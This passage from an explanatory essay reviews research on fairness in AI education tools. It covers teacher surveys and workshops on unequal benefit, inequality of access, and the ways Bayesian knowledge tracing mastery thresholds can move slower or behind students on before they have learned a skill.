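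The counts are a little less reliable than they appear. Eight of the 55 teachers wrote their rubrics in groups, and the researchers credited each member with all of the group's criteria, so one group of four could add four to a count. The organizers also favored applicants who seemed open to new ideas, and about three-quarters of the participants said they were not skeptical of AI in education. More skeptical teachers might have asked for less personalization or none.

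### How much weight teachers give fairness

A rubric written in ten minutes lists the criteria a teacher thought of, but doesn't show what she would give up to meet them. In *Responsible AI in Education*, Yin, Karumbaiah and Acquaye (2025) tried to measure these tradeoffs by surveying 98 K-12 teachers. They randomly assigned each teacher to read about one of three imaginary tools: an essay grader, a science tutor that personalizes content, or a system that helps manage the class. The teachers then answered questions about five values: fairness, safety, transparency, student autonomy and performance.

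Teachers answered three kinds of question: how important a value was, what they would do in a described situation, and how they would weigh two values against each other. Yin and colleagues scored every answer from −2 to 2, with higher scores meaning more weight on the value.

| Value | Median overall score | Average when rating importance | Average when choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1.5 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
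| Safety | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| Transparency | 1.0 | 1.59 | 0.78 |
| Student autonomy | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.03 |
| Performance | 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.35 |

Fairness and safety had the highest medians, though neither was statistically significantly different from transparency. All five values scored lower when teachers had to choose an action. Fairness fell by about one point and performance by almost two.

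Yin and colleagues call this a value-action gap and suggest that practical constraints may make it hard for teachers to act on their ideals. That may be right, but the question format could also explain the gap. A teacher can rate five things "very important" without giving anything up, whereas choosing one action means passing up another. The researchers also had to decide how many points each action was worth, and different scoring could have made the gap larger or smaller. The "actions" were answers on a questionnaire, so the gap doesn't show that teachers behave less fairly in class than they say they would.

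When fairness and performance conflicted, teachers clearly favored fairness (p < 0.0001). They had no clear preference between autonomy and performance, or between transparency and safety. The preference for fairness is the survey's best evidence that fairness matters to teachers, but how to interpret it depends on what they thought they were giving up. In their comments, some treated performance mainly as saving time. One wrote that if essays needed a manual check to make sure the grades were fair, checking them was part of the job. That teacher is offering to give up some of their own time. Accepting a tool from which students learn less overall, for the sake of a smaller gap between them, is a much bigger sacrifice, and the survey result doesn't show that teachers would make it.

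The survey also combines different ideas of fairness. Yin and colleagues describe fairness as "equitable treatment and outcomes", although equal treatment and equal outcomes can require opposite things. In the comments they quote under fairness, one teacher rejects any classroom tool that "perpetuates separation and bias", while another says that students have their own learning styles and benefit from varied teaching. The first teacher could be objecting to a tool that puts Ines and Tom on different paths, and the second seems to be defending one. A developer who knew only that both teachers had high fairness scores wouldn't know whether to build such a tool.

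*Toward Teacher-Centered AI Design*, a companion paper by Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues on the same 98 teachers, suggests that their fairness scores may partly reflect how they like to teach. Scores tended to be lower among teachers who favored teacher-led lessons (a correlation of −0.27) and those who favored behaviorism, meaning structured lessons with measurable goals and reinforcement (−0.33). These modest correlations account for about 7% and 11% of the variation in scores, and neither link was statistically significant in a model that also included the type of tool and the makeup of the class. Some of these teachers may care about fairness just as much but think it means giving everyone the same well-run lesson.

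The sample was also quite uniform. The researchers recruited through a midwestern university's contacts and local schools, and 91 of the 98 teachers were white and 70 were politically liberal. The survey results also conflict slightly with those from the summit. In the survey, teachers of older students leaned further toward fairness over performance, but at the summit, high school participants were less likely than elementary participants to write criteria about equity, a category that includes accessibility and cultural relevance. Both comparisons are exploratory, so neither supports much of a conclusion about grade level.

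### Six cases about unequal benefit

Asking teachers about specific tools, and who wins or loses from them, helps show what they mean by fairness. Karumbaiah and colleagues did this in workshops with 29 teachers, 14 in the United States and 15 in the Philippines. They asked the teachers to imagine an AI tool that gives feedback on student essays, then presented six cases that differ in who benefits, who loses and when.

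| Case | What the tool does | How teachers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit without harm | Improves one group's learning and leaves the other's unchanged | Mostly saw no fairness problem |
| Benefit with harm | Improves one group's learning, but the other group learns less than it would with a feasible alternative | Split |
| Unequal benefit | Improves everyone's learning, but one group's more | Often accepted this for learning itself; split when college admission was at stake |
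| Delayed benefit | Makes a group's learning worse at first but better in the long term | Some were open to it; others wanted strong evidence |
| Redress | Improves everyone's learning, and a historically disadvantaged group's more | Mostly saw no fairness problem |
| Risk | Very probably improves learning, with a small chance of harming it or of showing students racist, sexist or xenophobic content | Split |

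The workshops used a method from moral philosophy called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgments about cases with the general principles they believe in. When the two clash, they revise whichever they have less reason to trust. A judgment is less trustworthy, for example, if it serves the person's own interests or if reasonable people dispute it. The teachers discussed the cases in groups of three or four and then all together, and did not have to reach a consensus.

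The teachers agreed most when a tool left no students worse off. One described a tool that helps only one group as "just extra support for some students". They were similarly unconcerned about a tool that helps historically disadvantaged students more. One said that schools already give extra resources to underserved students, and another said that if the aim is for disadvantaged students to catch up, of course they should benefit more.

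These two points of agreement rest on different reasons, which can conflict. Suppose a tool helps a disadvantaged group more, and the students are competing for a fixed number of college places. Other students can then lose places even if their scores rise, as when tool Y moved 15 of the 100 places from group A to group B in the earlier example. Teachers who approve of unequal benefits because nobody loses should now object, while those who approve because the disadvantaged group is catching up should be pleased, since getting more of them into college is a large part of what catching up is for. None of the six cases combines redress with competition, so we don't know which reason these teachers would keep, and a seventh case could test this.

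The no-loss condition is also easier to meet in theory than in a classroom. Software can comment on one more essay without taking anything from other students. But if the comments confuse some students and the teacher has to explain them, she has less time for the rest of the class.

Teachers disagreed about cases where one group learned less than it could have. One said that if most students learn more, the outcome is still positive overall. Another was uncomfortable with "sacrificing some students for efficiency". The first teacher's view is close to the standard of greatest total learning. The second teacher may give priority to the group that is worse off, or may think that no group should lose. Those two views can lead to different judgments when the group that loses was already ahead.

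Thinking about competition changed some teachers' minds during the workshop. One had first thought unequal improvement was fine, but found it less fair after comparing it with the college admissions case. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to prompt this kind of revision. The teacher noticed that the earlier judgment had depended on an assumption about what the learning was for, even though they had discovered no new fact about the tool.

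That distinction is sensible but hard for a school to apply, because the same learning usually serves both purposes. Essay feedback in seventh grade mostly helps students write better. By eleventh grade, better writing also means better grades and a better college application. A teacher who accepts unequal benefits in one case but not the other would need to know where the first ends and the second begins, and there may be no clear boundary.

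Teachers disagreed partly about how large a risk they would accept. One would still consider using a tool if the chance of harm was small and the benefit was real. Another thought that even a small chance of exposing students to racist content was too much. Whether a chance seems small can depend on how many students use the tool. Suppose the chance of a racist comment is 1 in 10,000 each time the tool gives feedback. For one student with one essay, that is tiny. But if 500 students at a school get feedback every week for 36 weeks, the tool produces 18,000 sets of comments, and the school should expect about two racist ones a year. So two teachers could disagree about the tool because one was imagining a single student and the other a whole school. They could also disagree even if they had the same numbers, since one of them may think that better essays never justify racist harm.

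Karumbaiah and colleagues conclude that teachers treat fairness as conditional and context-sensitive "rather than rule-based". Their transcripts support the claim that it is conditional and context-sensitive well. Teachers kept naming facts that would change their answer, such as the kind of harm, how likely it was, and how sure they could be of a long-term gain. One teacher said that seeing all the cases together showed there was no single rule.

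But a conditional judgment can still follow a rule. For example, a developer or a school board could apply "Accept unequal gains unless students are competing for something scarce", at least roughly. If teachers already use rules like this but hadn't spelled them out before, more workshops should gradually produce something a school can write down. If they judge each case afresh, a written policy will keep getting cases wrong, and teachers will need to be able to overrule it. We can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth, because the teachers didn't try to write rules and test them on new cases.

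Karumbaiah and colleagues don't report how many teachers took each side in any case, so "mostly agreed" and "split" are their reading of the transcripts. They quote 11 of the 29 teachers. The quoted objections to harming one group and to risking racist content come from the same teacher. The researchers write that others felt the same way, but don't say how many.

Eleven of the participants taught in higher education, nine of them in the Philippines. Another 16 were K-12 classroom teachers, and two had administrative or support roles. This mix complicates the comparison between countries, because most of the American participants were schoolteachers and most of the Filipino ones weren't.

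### What changed after the workshop

In a short survey before and after the workshop, the teachers also rated how strongly they agreed that "Using AI tools can reinforce bias and/or unfair treatment of students" in six areas of their teaching, on a four-point scale. Afterward, they agreed more strongly overall (p = 0.0039). If teachers were equally likely to raise or lower their ratings, a shift at least this lopsided would happen about four times in a thousand.

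The median answer was 3 out of 4 both before and after in every area, but a median is only the middle answer and can stay the same while answers on either side of it change. For example, if nine teachers gave a higher answer afterwards and the other twenty gave the same one, the statistical test would give p = 0.0039, and the median could easily still be 3. So the result shows that the changes were mostly in one direction, but not that most teachers changed their answers or that anyone's answer changed by much.

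The change was statistically significant in five of the six areas, including personalized or adaptive instruction (p = 0.0075). Testing six areas raises the risk of a false positive, but the personalized instruction result would remain significant even under a strict correction, which would require a p-value below about 0.0083.

It is much less clear what caused the change. The study had no control group of similar teachers who answered the survey twice but did something else in between. Some participants might have changed their answers anyway, and others might have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Karumbaiah and colleagues list social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good, as something for future work. A fairer test would compare their six cases with an ordinary discussion of AI and fairness, because almost any such discussion might have had the same effect.

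The question's wording is also a problem, because it asks whether AI *can* reinforce bias or unfair treatment. People who have just spent a workshop imagining ways AI could be unfair will find it easier to agree that it can, but they may still think this is rare or no worse than what happens without AI. The question also joins bias and unfair treatment with "and/or", so a teacher who worries about only one of them gives the same answer as a teacher who worries about both. It doesn't ask about any of the six cases either. The survey therefore gives some evidence that the workshop made teachers more alert to unfairness, but little that it made them better at judging it. The discussions are better evidence of improved judgment, since some teachers noticed their own assumptions during them.

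### Who has anything to personalize

The six cases assume that both groups can use the tool. For teachers in poorly equipped schools, access is often the main fairness problem. In *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 K-12 teachers, ten each in the United States, South Africa and Taiwan. They asked how these teachers teach students to use generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images), rather than how they use AI to teach. They also recruited people with an interest in AI and inequality, which helps explain why the interviewees had a lot to say about it.

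Several South African teachers saw AI as a partial remedy for a shortage of books. One encouraged students to use it because the government's life science textbook covers only "the bare minimum". A teacher in a rural school thought students gave better exam answers after AI-guided assignments. These teachers knew that some students relied too heavily on AI, but thought this was better than having no material. In Taiwan, a special education teacher taught students with learning disabilities to ask ChatGPT how much they could cover before an exam if they studied an hour a day. She hoped they would keep planning this way for life.

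Other teachers described how the same technology could leave students behind. An American teacher's school gives every student a laptop, but some students have no internet at home. Another said that students from low-income families often lack basic skills such as using a keyboard. If an adaptive tutor treats slow answers as a sign of weak math, a slow typist may get easier problems than she needs. Power and internet outages are common enough in South Africa that the researchers had to reschedule or cancel six interview sessions.

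The optimistic and worried teachers mostly make different comparisons. The South African teachers compared their students with the same students before AI, when they had few books. The American teachers compared students without home internet with classmates who have it. Both groups could be right about the same tool, which might help every student but help the better-equipped ones more. This is the unequal-benefit case again, but here the inequality comes from the students' homes, not from what the software does with their answers.

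Teachers also worried that equal access wouldn't close the gap between students who use AI to understand the material better and those who use it to avoid doing the work. Xiao and colleagues describe a South African teacher who responds by having the class compare AI answers with those in the official textbooks. This seems a good habit to teach, though only classes with textbooks can do it.

### Starting from interests or from gaps

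Most of these teachers judged a tool by who benefits from it. Al Rabanera, a high school algebra teacher who was on the summit's teacher advisory group, is more concerned with the information a tool starts with about a student. He argues in *The future of personalized learning cannot be built on technology alone* (Rabanera, 2026) that personalization too often begins with a low score or a missing skill. His students arrive already knowing that their school considers them "remedial" or "low-performing". He thinks a tool that starts from the same information will further entrench an old approach.

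Rabanera would rather start with what students care about. A student he calls Kyle asked why he had to learn something his phone could solve in two seconds. Rabanera asked about Kyle's interests, which were cars, music and making money, and used AI to generate problems about car loans and monthly payments. He reports that Kyle became more confident, and that the work showed him more about Kyle's ability than a worksheet or test score could have.

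This fairness concern is different from bias or unequal benefit. A tool could estimate every student's skills accurately and raise everyone's scores, and Rabanera could still object that it treats some students mainly as collections of gaps. Neither the summit's count of fairness criteria nor a comparison of test scores would necessarily capture this concern.

Shuller, an English teacher, makes a related complaint about reading in *We Must Stop Using AI to 'Level-Down' Our Students*. Shuller recalls being dazzled by an AI tool that rewrites texts at a student's reading level, but now thinks such tools deprive weaker readers of a struggle they need, and that teachers should instead help them through the harder text. At the summit, 26 teachers wanted accessibility, which included adjustable reading levels, and 20 wanted productive struggle. Shuller argues that a tool can provide accessibility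 by taking away productive struggle, and that it does this to the students who are already behind.

Building lessons around students' interests has its own risks. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna reports on research in which a chatbot was asked to make a geometry lesson more exciting and suggested Minecraft. Students might have enjoyed the lesson, but they would have had trouble finding a radius because the game's world is made of blocks. A teacher is less likely to catch such a mismatch if the AI writes a separate lesson around each student's hobby.

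Teachers also can't tell from a student's interests what the student needs to learn next. Kyle may love cars, but a car loan problem won't help him much if he can't work out a percentage. Rabanera says the loan problems showed him where Kyle got stuck, so he does use information about gaps. But he gathers it while Kyle is doing work that Kyle has some reason to do, and he doesn't use it to decide in advance how hard that work will be.

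Ines's program did the opposite when it moved her to an earlier grade's material after two wrong answers. Rabanera warns that without care, "AI will sort students according to what they cannot do yet", and he would presumably have let her start on ratios, with problems about something she cared about. That might well be better for her, but his evidence is one student, Kyle, whose progress he judged himself. A skeptic would want to know whether Kyle could still do the math when the problem wasn't about cars.

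## Moving on at mastery, and when it fails slower learners

Ines's program sent her back to equivalent fractions after two wrong answers, and it also determines when she can move on. If she moves on too early, she starts ratios without the understanding of fractions she needs, but staying too long means reviewing old material while Tom learns new topics.

Many tutors make this decision with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. Neural networks now predict students' next answers better, but Zambrano, Zhang and Baker write in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (2024) that the older method is still the most used in practice, partly because it is stable and easy to implement.

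### Estimating whether a student knows a skill

The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and never forgets it. For each skill, the software needs four probabilities:

- the chance that the student knows the skill before the first question
- the chance *t* that a student who doesn't know it learns it from any one question
- the chance *g* that a student who doesn't know it guesses the right answer
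- the chance *s* that a student who knows it slips and answers wrong

Call the current estimate that Ines knows the skill *p*. After each answer, the software compares how likely that answer would be from a student who knows the skill and from one who doesn't. This gives a revised estimate *q*:

- after a right answer, *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]
- after a wrong answer, *q* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

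The software then adds the chance that she has just learned the skill from the question, so the next *p* is *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*. It repeats this until *p* reaches the mastery threshold, often 0.95, and then moves her to the next skill.

The four probabilities usually come from fitting the model to many students' answers at once. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated students to see what happens when some learn faster than others. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill from each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. No student knew the skill at the start, and all had a 20% chance of guessing right and a 20% chance of slipping. The researchers then fitted one model to 200 students drawn from both groups, much as a company might fit one model to all its users. The fitted probabilities were 7.1% for knowing the skill at the start, 9.6%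 for learning it from each question, 20.9% for guessing right and 20.3% for slipping.

With those numbers, a right answer to the first question gives *q* = (0.071 × 0.797) / (0.071 × 0.797 + 0.929 × 0.209), or about 0.23, and the learning step raises this to 0.30. Here is the estimate after each of four right answers in a row, under the mixed model and under the true probabilities for each kind of student.

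| Right answers in a row | Mixed model | True for slow learners | True for fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

After the fourth answer, software using the mixed model moves the student on. If she is a slow learner, the correct estimate of the probability that she knows the skill is only 0.84, so about one in six slow learners with this record don't know it. One more right answer would have raised the estimate to 0.96.

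A wrong answer after three right ones lowers the mixed model's estimate from 0.89 to 0.71, and the student then needs two more right answers to move on. A wrong answer to the first question, however, raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.11, because the learning step adds more than the wrong answer takes away. For a student who keeps answering wrong, the estimate settles at about 0.13. The formula can't account for the possibility that the questions aren't teaching her anything.

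### Who moves on without the skill

Doroudi and Brunskill tested several rules for moving on with 5,000 simulated students of each kind. They counted the students who moved on without learning the skill, and the extra questions the others answered after learning it.

| Rule for moving on | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Average extra questions (slow, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
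| Mixed model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0, 5.1 |
| Separate, true model for each kind | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6, 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4, 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9, 9.8 |

ASSISTments, an online math platform, has used a simple rule that lets students move on after three correct answers in a row. The rule has no model of the student and treats everyone identically, yet slow learners are about eleven times as likely as fast learners to move on without learning the skill. Slow learners answer 20 questions on average before learning it, compared with about three for fast learners, so they have more chances to get three in a row right by guessing.

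Giving everyone the same amount of practice would produce much larger gaps than these. With ten questions each, about 60% of slow learners and 3% of fast learners would finish without the skill. Doroudi and Brunskill calculated that equal practice could match the mixed model's gap only by giving students about 46 extra questions on average, instead of about five. By their measure, knowledge tracing was therefore much fairer than equal practice, though it still favored fast learners.

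A 5.5% failure rate per skill also accumulates over a course. If each of the 40 skills in Ines's course works like the simulated one, a slow learner would finish missing about two skills on average. The chance of missing at least one would be 90% for a slow learner and 11% for a fast learner. The true pattern could be worse because real skills build on each other, or better if a student picks up fractions while working on ratios.

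One remedy is to use the true model for each kind of student. Slow learners then get less than one extra question per skill, and their failure rate falls to 3%. Fast learners get almost two fewer questions per skill, but more of them move on without the skill, because the mixed model had been giving them more practice than the 0.95 threshold requires. Another remedy, requiring five right answers in a row, almost eliminates failures for everyone but adds about 5.5 questions per skill. Over 40 skills, at a minute a question, that is more than three and a half hours of practice on things the student already knows.

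Students using real tutoring software already over-practice a lot. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) reports that a considerable number of students using the math tutor Lynnette kept practicing after their predicted error rate had fallen below 5%, and that this happened on every skill.

This was partly known before 2019. Corbett and Anderson noticed in 1994 that their model gave below-average students too little practice and above-average students too much. Khan Academy later required ten right answers in a row, and found that students who took longer to reach that streak were still more likely to miss the next question.

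### When the theory of learning is wrong

Corbett and Anderson tried adjusting the model to each student, which improved its predictions of test scores. But in later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower on the test, even though the model had predicted that nearly all students had mastered the material.

Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that Bayesian knowledge tracing may rest on the wrong theory of learning. It assumes that a student goes from not knowing a skill to knowing it in a single step. In a rival theory, the additive factors model, students improve a little with each question. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *rn*)), where *a* is the student's starting ability, *r* is the learning rate and *n* is the number of questions so far.

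They simulated students who learn in this gradual way, with a rate of 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. A typical student starts with a 12% chance of answering correctly. At the slow rate, that student needs 40 questions to reach 50% and about 99 to reach 95%. At the fast rate, the student needs half as many.

When Doroudi and Brunskill fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing to these students' answers, the resulting model was badly wrong. Its slip probability was 0.41, so a student who "knows" the skill would get only 59% of questions right. Software using that model moved slow learners on when they had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly, and fast learners at 60%. Fitting a separate model to each group left the same 11-point gap and moved both groups on even earlier, at 45% and 56%. Estimating a student's learning speed more accurately doesn't help much if the software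 uses the wrong model of learning.

Software that used the gradual model moved both fast and slow learners on at about 95%, partly because these simulated students were built to learn gradually. In a harder test, the software used the gradual model on students who learn all at once. Only 0.2% of slow learners then moved on without the skill, but slow learners answered 19 extra questions per skill, twice as many as fast learners. The gradual model therefore seems safer if nobody knows which theory is right, though slow learners do most of the extra work.

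### Two definitions of an equitable tutor

Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable when students from different demographic groups reach the same level of knowledge. A tutor can meet this definition even if slower learners take longer, which they say may be unavoidable. They acknowledge that a tutor could also meet it by giving everyone huge amounts of practice, so they prefer tutors that give less unnecessary practice. A tutor that taught nobody anything could meet the definition as well, which is the leveling-down problem again.

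In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) include time in their definition of equity. An equitable tutor teaches every student all the skills, with the fewest questions that student needs. They base this on two principles from medical ethics, doing the best for people and not harming them, and they count unnecessary exercises as a harm. No tutor can meet this definition, because that would require knowing how a student learns before the first question, but the definition can still rank some tutors. Of two tutors that teach the same number of skills, one is more equitable if it takes no longer than the other for any student.

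To get closer to the ideal, Tschiatschek and colleagues built a model that estimates what kind of learner a student is. It starts with several sets of probabilities, such as one for slow learners and one for fast learners, and weights them equally. After each answer, it increases the weight of whichever set made that answer more likely. Its estimate of the probability that the student knows the skill is the weighted average of the sets' estimates.

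This changes little on the first skill. Four right answers in a row are almost five times as likely from a fast learner as from a slow one, so the weights shift to about 82% fast and 18% slow. The combined estimate is then 0.96, so a slow learner with a lucky start still moves on. But the weights carry over to the next skill, so the model improves with more data on the student. Here are the results after 20 skills, with 200 simulated students of each kind and a threshold of 0.95.

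| Model | Slow learners: skills learned, questions | Fast learners: skills learned, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 94.5%, 467 | 99.7%, 170 |
| Individualized | 96.7%, 493 | 96.7%, 120 |
| True model for each kind | 97.6%, 493 | 97.2%, 121 |

The individualized model did almost as well as it would have if each student had been labeled slow or fast from the start. It also worked fairly well for a third kind of student, whose learning rate lay between the two it had been given. However, it assumes that a student learns every skill at the same rate. For a student who is quick at geometry and slow at fractions, it would carry the wrong weights from one to the other.

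The same researchers also found that a tutor can teach one group of students much less than another even when its model predicts both groups' answers equally well. Such a tutor would pass a natural check for bias called group parity, which requires predictions to be equally accurate for different groups. The researchers measured accuracy by how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a test with two new groups of simulated students, one model scored 0.672 for the first group and 0.673 for the second. When a tutor used that model, the first group learned 29% of the 20 skills and the second learned 75%.

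The model did this with a learning probability of 0.65, which was far too high for either group. The estimate rose to 0.65 after the first question, whatever the student answered, and a right answer to the second took it to 0.97. Students therefore got only about three questions per skill, which was enough for many of the faster learners but not for most of the slower ones. With each group's true model, both groups learned about 96% of the skills, although accuracy was less equal, at 0.739 and 0.671. The slower learners needed 308 questions to reach that level, and the faster learners needed 105.

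### Is it fair that some students work longer?

The answer is yes under both definitions, but it leaves out the extra time slow learners spend. With the mixed model, slow learners answered 2.7 times as many questions as fast learners. The individualized model closed the gap in skills learned but widened the gap in time, with slow learners answering 4.1 times as many questions.

The simulation can run until every student finishes, but a school year limits how much students can practice. Suppose Ines and Tom learn at the simulated rates, use the individualized model, and each have time for 240 questions. Tom needs about six questions per skill, so he completes all 40 skills in the course. Ines needs about 25, so she completes fewer than ten. They reach the same level on each skill they both finish, as Doroudi and Brunskill's definition requires, but not across the whole course. Doroudi and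 Brunskill acknowledge this problem and say that a proper definition for several skills must also count how many skills students learn.

Tschiatschek and colleagues' definition has a different gap, which is that it compares Ines only with what was possible for her, never with Tom. If 25 questions per skill really is the fewest that would work for her, then by this definition the tutor's only possible fault is running out of time. That seems right as a judgment of the software, but it leaves out the school's main decision, which is how much time Ines gets and what she gives up for it.

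If the school finds her extra hours, they have to come out of something else, such as art, recess or a teacher's afternoon. If it doesn't, someone has to choose which skills she will skip, or in a fixed software sequence she will miss the last thirty by default. A school that holds the threshold standard, and wants every student to learn enough, might do better to pick the ten or fifteen skills that matter most for next year and make sure she reaches those.

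Longer work is easiest to defend when the student needs every extra question, and much harder to defend when the extra questions are there to compensate for a bad model, as with the 19 more that slow learners answered under the gradual theory.

### Are the students slow, or behind?

Everything so far assumes that some students learn faster than others. In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues challenged that assumption in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*. They fitted a version of the gradual model, with a separate starting point and learning rate for each student, to 27 datasets from tutoring systems, online courses and educational games. The data covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college.

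*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) found that students differed a lot in where they started but much less in how fast they improved. A student at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 practice attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, while one at the 75th needed about four. For learning rate, students at those percentiles needed about eight and seven attempts, respectively. "They're making progress at the same rates," Koedinger told KQED, a public broadcaster.

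If that is right, Ines is behind, perhaps because her elementary school rushed through fractions, but she isn't a slow learner and will gain as much from each question as Tom does.

The mastery rule would still move Ines on too early more often than Tom, though the gap would be smaller. Suppose every student has a 10% chance of learning a skill from each question and a 20% chance of guessing right, but 60% of Tom's group already know the skill, compared with 10% of Ines's. If students move on after three right answers in a row, about 4% of Ines's group and 2% of Tom's would do so without the skill, because only students who don't yet know it can pass by guessing.

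More importantly, if students differ mainly in their starting points, a student who gets enough extra practice now can catch up, and might need less help with later topics that build on this one. If they differ in learning rate, the gap will reopen with every new topic. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, draw the hopeful conclusion from similarly small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a math tutor made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They stress that students who start behind will need more opportunities to practice than their peers. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports much the same pattern for college chemistry.

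But the small differences may partly come from which practice attempts the researchers included. In the original datasets, some students practiced a skill a handful of times and others hundreds of times. A mastery-based tutor stops giving students practice on a skill once they do well, so the long records tend to come from students who struggled. Improvement also usually slows with practice, so a line fitted to 300 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten.

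Lee and colleagues refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets. In the 20 datasets where they could usefully keep only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, doing so raised the spread in learning rates by a median of 118% but barely changed the spread in starting knowledge. They could also fit short and long practice records separately in nine datasets, and the spread in learning rates was larger among the short records in all nine. Based on the short records in one set of high school geometry data, a student one standard deviation above average learns about three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below. Based on the long records, the stronger student learns only about 1.4 times as fast.

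They don't claim that students learn at very different rates, since their shorter records aren't a perfect measure either. The replication by Simpson and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it used the same method on the same kind of data. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, also objects that the method counts only improvement during practice. A student who learns most of a topic from the explanation beforehand will appear to have started ahead, when she may have learned faster.

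The original finding came from students learning under favorable conditions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *the myth of the fast learner*, one of the researchers says the students were actively engaged, answering questions and getting immediate feedback. A student who clicks through the hints without reading them may improve more slowly for reasons that have little to do with ability.

Labeling a student a "slow learner" is risky for a tutor, but a tutor may not need the label. The individualized model of Tschiatschek and colleagues can account for students' different starting points as well as their different learning rates. But a school can't use it to determine whether giving one student the 13 questions they need, when another needs four, makes up for an earlier injustice.

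### What audits of real students have found

Researchers have recently started to check knowledge tracing for fairness on real students' answers. Zambrano and colleagues tested Bayesian knowledge tracing on 5,856 students who used MATHia in one northeastern American district. The model predicted students' next answers about equally well for every racial, gender and other demographic group they could examine, and for combinations of groups. This is reassuring about the model's predictions, but the simulated tutor that taught one group 29% of its skills would have passed a similar test. MATHia may also be a favorable case, because the company behind it has adjusted its content for years to suit this kind of model.

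Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, studied 8,549 MATHia students over two school years, comparing the quarter with the weakest estimated reading ability with everyone else. In 2021–22, the model predicted that the weaker readers would answer 70.8% of steps correctly on the first try, but they answered 68.7% correctly. It predicted 75.2% for the other students, who reached 77.6%. The model therefore overestimated the weaker readers and underestimated the others by about the same amount. The next year's errors were in the same directions but smaller.

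In 1994, Corbett and Anderson described this pattern of overestimating weaker students and underestimating stronger ones. But an error of about two percentage points is small, and Stinar and colleagues didn't follow students to see whether it moved anyone on too early.

They also report that the model was biased against weaker readers on 36 of the 50 skills they studied, meaning that it predicted lower mastery for them. For applying exponents, the gap was 26 percentage points. That gap could be accurate if the weaker readers knew less about exponents. But if they knew the math and misread the question, the tutor will give them more exponent problems when they need help with reading. Stinar and colleagues suggest estimating reading as a separate skill, which would let the software distinguish the two cases. A standard statistical correction, which gives some students' records more weight when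 fitting the model, made almost no difference.

The audit closest to the mastery decision is Meng, Zhang and Lin's *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026). They used four public datasets, from the United States, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, to work out which students six models would have moved on at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99. They then compared the quarter of students with the weakest earlier records to the quarter with the strongest.

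Raising the threshold did not reliably narrow the gap between the two groups' performance on their next few questions. Where the gap did narrow, this was partly because fewer of the weaker students passed, and those who did were unusually strong for their group. In the most extreme case, the stronger group was 3.26 times as likely to reach the threshold. In these data, students like Ines often didn't move on under a stricter rule, even though such a rule would seem to protect them from moving on too early.

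The records make the threshold look harsher than it would be in a live tutor. A student who stopped after six questions counts as never having reached it, but a tutor using that threshold would have given her a seventh. Some of the students counted as not advancing would have practiced longer instead.

Meng and colleagues also found that the same number can be lenient in one model and severe in another. At a threshold of 0.80, Bayesian knowledge tracing would have moved students on in 89% of cases in the American data, and one neural network in only 11%. The two numbers measure different things. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the chance that a student knows the skill, and the neural network estimates the chance that her next answer is right. A student who certainly knows a skill, but slips one time in five, can never have more than an 80% chance of a right answer. So a company that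 replaced its old model with a neural network and kept the threshold could hold back most of its students without meaning to. (Their Bayesian model predicted answers barely better than chance, which may be part of why changing its threshold had so little effect.)

They suggest that developers set limits directly, for example by requiring that at least 40% of the weakest quarter of students reach the mastery threshold and that the strongest quarter be no more than twice as likely to reach it. In 81% of the combinations of model and dataset, at least one threshold met limits of this kind. Setting such limits would at least make developers look at who gets held back, though a tutor could meet them by moving students on before they're ready.

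In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues tested how a stricter threshold affects learning by assigning different thresholds to similar students in ALEKS, an adaptive tutor made by their employer. According to Meng and colleagues, the stricter threshold modestly improved how much students remembered, though the effect varied between students and subjects. Stinar and colleagues cite another study, by Prihar and colleagues, in which students learned significantly more overall with a lower threshold because they got to more topics. These results are compatible, since the first is about remembering a topic and the second is about learning across many. For Ines, the better threshold depends on how much of the ratio unit she could follow with a shaky grasp of fractions.

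## Equal accuracy across student groups

Zambrano and colleagues tested knowledge tracing for group parity and found that it predicted MATHia students' answers about equally well across racial and gender groups. Group parity has several definitions, some based on accuracy and some on error rates, and software can meet one while failing another.

### Two groups, one detector

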